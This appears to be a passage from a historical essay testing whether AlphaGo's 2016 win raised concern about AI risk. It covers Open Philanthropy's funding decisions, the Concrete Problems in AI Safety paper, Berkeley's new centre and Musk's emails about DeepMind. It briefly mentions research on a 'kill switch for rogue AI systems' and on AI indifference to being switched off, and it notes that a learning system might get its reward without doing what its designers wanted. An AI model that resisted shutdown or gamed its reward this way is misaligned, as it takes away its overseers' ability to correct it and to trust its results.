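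Selman's main reason was that machine perception had begun to work. For fifty years researchers had developed methods of reasoning and planning on the assumption that some other system would identify what was in front of the machine. No system could do this well. Selman said that even Stanley, a well-known self-driving car of 2005, "drove around 'blind'". Once a program could recognise what was in a camera image, researchers could connect it to those older methods. The ImageNet result is therefore more important than it looks, because better labelling of photographs might make half a century of other work usable in the real world. Selman also mentioned deep learning, which few had expected to succeed, and commercial interest on a scale the field had never seen.

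His account is limited because he gave no figures for how many researchers had changed their minds, and he was speaking at a meeting he had helped to organise. Ng and Etzioni had sat on the same panel and seen the same progress but remained sceptical. Progress evidently made researchers more willing to discuss the danger without convincing all of them that it was real.

The best evidence that organisation mattered comes from the response to Joy's warning. His readers were alarmed, some offered money, and a few had good ideas about what to do next, but nobody had the job of turning the offers into a campaign. That left it to Joy, who had other work and disliked his own proposals. The gap of more than two years between the ImageNet win and FLI's letter also counts slightly against the view that progress in AI was enough on its own.

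Progress in AI is probably a slightly better single explanation for the difference, because of what was already in place in 2009. AAAI had members, conferences, a front-page story and a suggestion for research. FHI and MIRI existed too, and Thiel was rich enough to pay for a meeting. But the researchers lacked a reason to hurry. Five years later, Selman said that many of them had found one, though the progress he described was spread across the whole field. In his slides he credited perception, data, faster computers and large engineering teams, and didn't mention DeepMind or Atari.

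## AlphaGo in 2016 as a later test

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The match is a rough test of the technical explanation. If news of what AI could do made people afraid in 2014 and 2015, a greater and far more publicized success by the same company should have caused a second jump in concern, and some of the newly worried people should have mentioned AlphaGo.

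Announcement dates alone can't show whether the AlphaGo match prompted a grant or a research centre. These take months to arrange, so people may have started work on one before the match and announced it afterwards.

### Why the match was news

Go is harder for computers than chess, partly because players have more choices. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves and a Go player about 250. The number of ways a game might continue over the next four moves is therefore roughly

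$$35^4 \approx 1.5 \text{ million in chess, and } 250^4 \approx 3.9 \text{ billion in Go.}$$

It is also hard to tell who is winning in the middle of a game of Go, whereas a chess program can learn a good deal by counting the pieces. This is why many experts expected people to keep beating Go programs for years. Bostrom had guessed about a decade.

AlphaGo used deep learning for both problems. One network suggested promising moves, so the program could ignore most others, and another estimated who would win from a given position. DeepMind trained them on games between strong human players and on games that AlphaGo played against itself.

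In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, and DeepMind announced the result in *Nature* on 27 January 2016. AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul from 9 to 15 March. DeepMind later said that more than 200 million people watched the match, whereas it had presented the Atari preprint at a specialist workshop.

Some specialists were less impressed than the public. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that it was "debatable" whether the result should have surprised anyone, given how much money and hardware had gone into the program.

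Within days of the match, the South Korean government announced a large AI investment programme, and the country's president credited the "AlphaGo shock". But the government feared falling behind in building AI, not losing control of it.

Newspaper coverage would be more direct evidence of public concern about AI risk, but Fast and Horvitz's figures for the New York Times don't help much. They end two months after the match and include too few mentions of losing control of AI to show a jump that spring. Grants and research programmes are easier to date, and the people who arranged them often explained their reasons. However, this evidence shows how donors and researchers reacted better than it shows how the public did.

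### How Open Philanthropy chose AI risk

On 29 April 2016, about six weeks after the match, Open Philanthropy announced that AI risk would be a "major priority" that year (Karnofsky, *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*). Karnofsky and another senior staff member would spend significant time on it, and Daniel Dewey, who had helped draft the research-priorities paper attached to the open letter, would work on it full-time. From the date alone, AlphaGo looks like a plausible cause of the decision.

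But Karnofsky had been thinking about the subject since 2007. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* describes how his views changed. At first he found the argument interesting but assumed it had some serious flaw, because hardly any experts endorsed it. In 2012 he published a long criticism of MIRI. He suspected the flaw was MIRI's assumption that people would build AI as an "agent", which pursues goals, when they could build it as a "tool".

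Karnofsky began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues mostly seemed uninterested in the danger or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have reasons for dismissing it. Open Philanthropy started a brief investigation in January 2014, the month Google bought DeepMind, but Karnofsky does not mention the purchase among his reasons.

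Karnofsky's "most dramatic update" came from the publication of *Superintelligence* and the reaction to it. He had skimmed the book before it was published, thought it made much the same case as MIRI, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention, Stuart Russell agreed with its central concern, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak. The Puerto Rico meeting then strengthened his impression that researchers had no decisive objection.

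Technical progress also influenced him, though he ranked it below these events. As he learned more about deep learning and reinforcement learning, and saw how excited people were about them, he came to think that an effective agent might be easier to build than an effective tool. He also realised that people might find it very hard to see how such a system reached its decisions. DeepMind's Atari player was an agent of this kind, which gives the technical explanation some support. Progress had weakened an objection he had held for years before AlphaGo appeared.

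By September 2015 Open Philanthropy had helped fund the Future of Life Institute's grants and was trying Dewey out as a contractor. That year Karnofsky changed his mind about how soon very powerful AI might arrive, but he did not give AlphaGo as a reason.

The match could still have affected the final decision. Karnofsky based the April announcement on investigations "over the last few months", which probably included March. In May, he explained why he gave at least a 10% chance to "transformative AI" (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) within twenty years. He listed AlphaGo as one of four examples of recent progress, along with image recognition, speech recognition and the spread of deep learning to new tasks, including Atari games. He left out self-driving cars and the *Jeopardy!* victory, both of which Hawking and his co-authors had used, because his advisers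 did not think these examples had impressed academic researchers.

In the same post, Karnofsky also cited AlphaGo to argue that creativity might not be a major obstacle for machines, noting that commentators had found its play creative. But in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he used the Atari program to explain the danger, and warned about its successors much as the research-priorities paper had.

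For that post, Open Philanthropy had spent about two months asking AI researchers what they thought of its plans. It requested 35 conversations and held 25, most of them with professors or senior researchers in industry. Karnofsky found fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, although a few prominent researchers who might have been sceptical declined to talk. Most of the researchers it spoke to had apparently not spent much time thinking about AI risk. If AlphaGo had alarmed them, more of them would probably have looked into the risk by then.

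### Whether the money increased because of AlphaGo

Open Philanthropy recommended about $11 million in AI-risk grants in 2016, according to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*. Half went to a new centre at Berkeley, $2.4 million to Bengio's institute in Montreal, about $2 million to FHI and $500,000 to MIRI. The total was roughly nine times the $1,186,000 it had contributed to the Future of Life Institute's grants in 2015.

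Much of this increase had nothing to do with AI. Open Philanthropy had spent 2015 mainly on hiring and had planned to make many more grants in 2016. Its recommendations in all fields rose from less than $20 million to more than $100 million. The share that went to AI risk was therefore at least

$$\frac{1.186}{20} \approx 6\%$$

in 2015 and at most

$$\frac{11}{100} = 11\%$$

in 2016, so it less than doubled.

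Open Philanthropy gave a little over $21 million to biosecurity in 2016, nearly twice what it gave to AI risk, although biosecurity had no equivalent of AlphaGo. The organisation was giving more to several causes at once. AI risk had seemed likely to receive less than biosecurity, since Karnofsky had set a target of at least $10 million for biosecurity but said in April that there might not be many AI grants to make.

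In September 2016, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* described Open Philanthropy as the latest funder to make AI risk a major concern. That was a fair description of its spending, but Open Philanthropy had begun looking into the subject more than two years earlier.

### The safety research of June 2016

Several pieces of news about AI safety came out within a few weeks that June. DeepMind announced work with Oxford researchers on what eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* called a "kill switch for rogue AI systems". About two weeks later, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which became one of the best-known papers in the field. The White House also asked the public for comments on AI, including "safety and control issues", according to a MIRI newsletter.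 Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company, said doomsday scenarios deserved "thoughtful consideration".

This looks more like a second jump than anything else in 2016 does. It came three months after the match, about as long as people might need to produce a more substantial response than a newspaper article. But the kill switch, at least, was not a new idea, since FHI had published a report on indifference to being switched off in 2010.

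The origins of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* are harder to date. Amodei and his co-authors, from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, described five ways a learning system might cause an accident. For example, it might get its reward without doing what its designers wanted, or behave badly in situations unlike those it trained on. The paper opened with recent progress in AI generally, and mentioned Go alongside computer vision, video games and self-driving cars.

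In a conversation among Anthropic's founders, transcribed in Coconote's *Exploring AI Development and Safety*, one founder recalled that he and Chris Olah had started the paper at Google to connect the discussion of safety to the machine learning of the day. Another described the paper as almost a political project, which involved talking to about twenty researchers at Google to win support for publishing it. This founder thought it had mattered less for its choice of problems than as a "consensus building exercise", because many people still did not take safety seriously.

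Neither founder gave a starting date. Three months is probably enough time to write such a paper, so the authors could have begun after the match. But Amodei was interested in the subject before then. According to Open Philanthropy, he joined Karnofsky at a meeting with MIRI in 2013. Paul Christiano, another author, had attended the Puerto Rico meeting. Karnofsky (2016) disclosed in a post also called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that four of the authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy.

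Giving Google's reason for the paper, Olah (2016) wrote in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* that the risks had received a lot of public attention but that most of the discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper was therefore partly a response to the publicity of 2014–2015, much as the open letter had been a response to Hawking and Musk.

### The centre at Berkeley

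The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced on 29 August that it would receive $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy. Russell would lead the center, and Bart Selman, who had helped organise the Puerto Rico meeting, was among his collaborators. They planned to study, among other things, how machines could learn what people value by observing them.

According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), the funder's staff had discussed funding Russell's work with him several times, but talks about a centre became more concrete only after they made AI risk a priority that year. Most of the planning therefore probably took place after the match. But the centre depended on Open Philanthropy's decision to prioritise AI risk, that decision already had a long history, and Russell had been speaking publicly about the danger since 2013.

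Russell did not intend to announce such a centre without substantial new funding. He already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. Open Philanthropy chose him for two reasons, neither of which depended on AlphaGo beating Lee. He seemed more focused on these risks than any comparably senior academic it knew of, and it thought a centre at a major university would help establish the field.

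| What happened in 2016 | Announced | What came before the match |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a priority | 29 April | An investigation from January 2014 and a grant in 2015 |
| DeepMind and Oxford work on a kill switch | June | FHI's 2010 report on a related method |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | June | Starting date unknown, but Amodei had met MIRI in 2013 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 29 August | Several conversations about funding Russell, though probably not detailed plans |

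### Musk's email about DeepMind

"Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," Musk wrote to his OpenAI colleagues in 2016. Internal Tech Emails, a site that collects such documents, dates the message to 22 February, more than two weeks before the first game against Lee, which suggests Musk was not reacting to the match.

AlphaGo could still have prompted it, because the victory over Fan Hui had been public for nearly four weeks. In the passages quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, Musk says DeepMind is "obviously making major progress" but doesn't mention Go. He was writing about hiring at OpenAI, which was then about ten weeks old. He wanted it to do whatever was necessary to attract the best people, because he thought DeepMind would win otherwise.

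He also wrote that a victory for DeepMind would be very bad because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He objected to who would control the technology, which had troubled him since at least the end of 2013. The *Nature* paper may have made the danger seem closer, but he and Altman had agreed to create a rival to Google before AlphaGo beat any professional player.

Three days before the DeepMind email, Musk wrote in a message preserved in *OpenAI Email Archives* that he was surprised AI researchers were taking so long to "figure out concepts", since it didn't sound very hard to him. He evidently thought DeepMind was a formidable competitor but wasn't especially impressed by AI research as a whole.

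A later email gives better evidence that DeepMind's successes with games affected Musk. In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI's board, he told Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that OpenAI had no chance of staying relevant without a dramatic change. He linked to an article about AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, and added that DeepMind was doing much more than that. He had already feared DeepMind for years by then.

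One of Anthropic's founders is a better example of someone who acted because of technical progress. In 2014, about two years before the AlphaGo match, he was a journalist and began graphing the ImageNet results over time. He tried to get stories about them published, but people thought he was mad. He took research papers home to read and became convinced that something extraordinary was happening. In 2016 he left journalism to work on AI, and he still has emails calling it the worst mistake of his life. He credits the steady accumulation of results rather than any single one.

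### How much the test shows

If AlphaGo had no effect on concern about AI risk, this could be because the most receptive people were already convinced. That is plausible for Musk, Tallinn and Karnofsky, who had each given money or helped to direct it before the match. It is much less plausible for AI researchers, because most of those surveyed that May and June still thought Russell's problem could wait.

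A clear jump in concern about AI risk after AlphaGo would also have been ambiguous, but for a different reason. By 2016, someone frightened by AlphaGo could read *Superintelligence*, apply for a research grant or give money to an established institute. Much of this did not exist when DeepMind posted the Atari preprint. A large effect from AlphaGo might therefore have been partly due to the wave of concern in 2014–2015, and would not show that the much more obscure Atari result had started that wave.

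The evidence from donors and researchers fits continued growth better than a second jump. Funding and activity increased in 2016, but most of the increase followed from earlier decisions, and the people responsible rarely mentioned AlphaGo. AlphaGo could still have had some influence on the June announcements, given their timing. It could also have changed public opinion without affecting grants. Monthly counts of news stories and internet searches about AI risk would be a better test of that.

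This counts against the idea that one striking result is enough to set off a wave of concern, but less against the idea that many results gradually made the danger more believable. Karnofsky thought that AI risk would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes without the chance of transformative AI within twenty years, but he would have given it lower priority. He based his estimate of that chance partly on several years of progress in deep learning, and AlphaGo was the only example whose importance he questioned.
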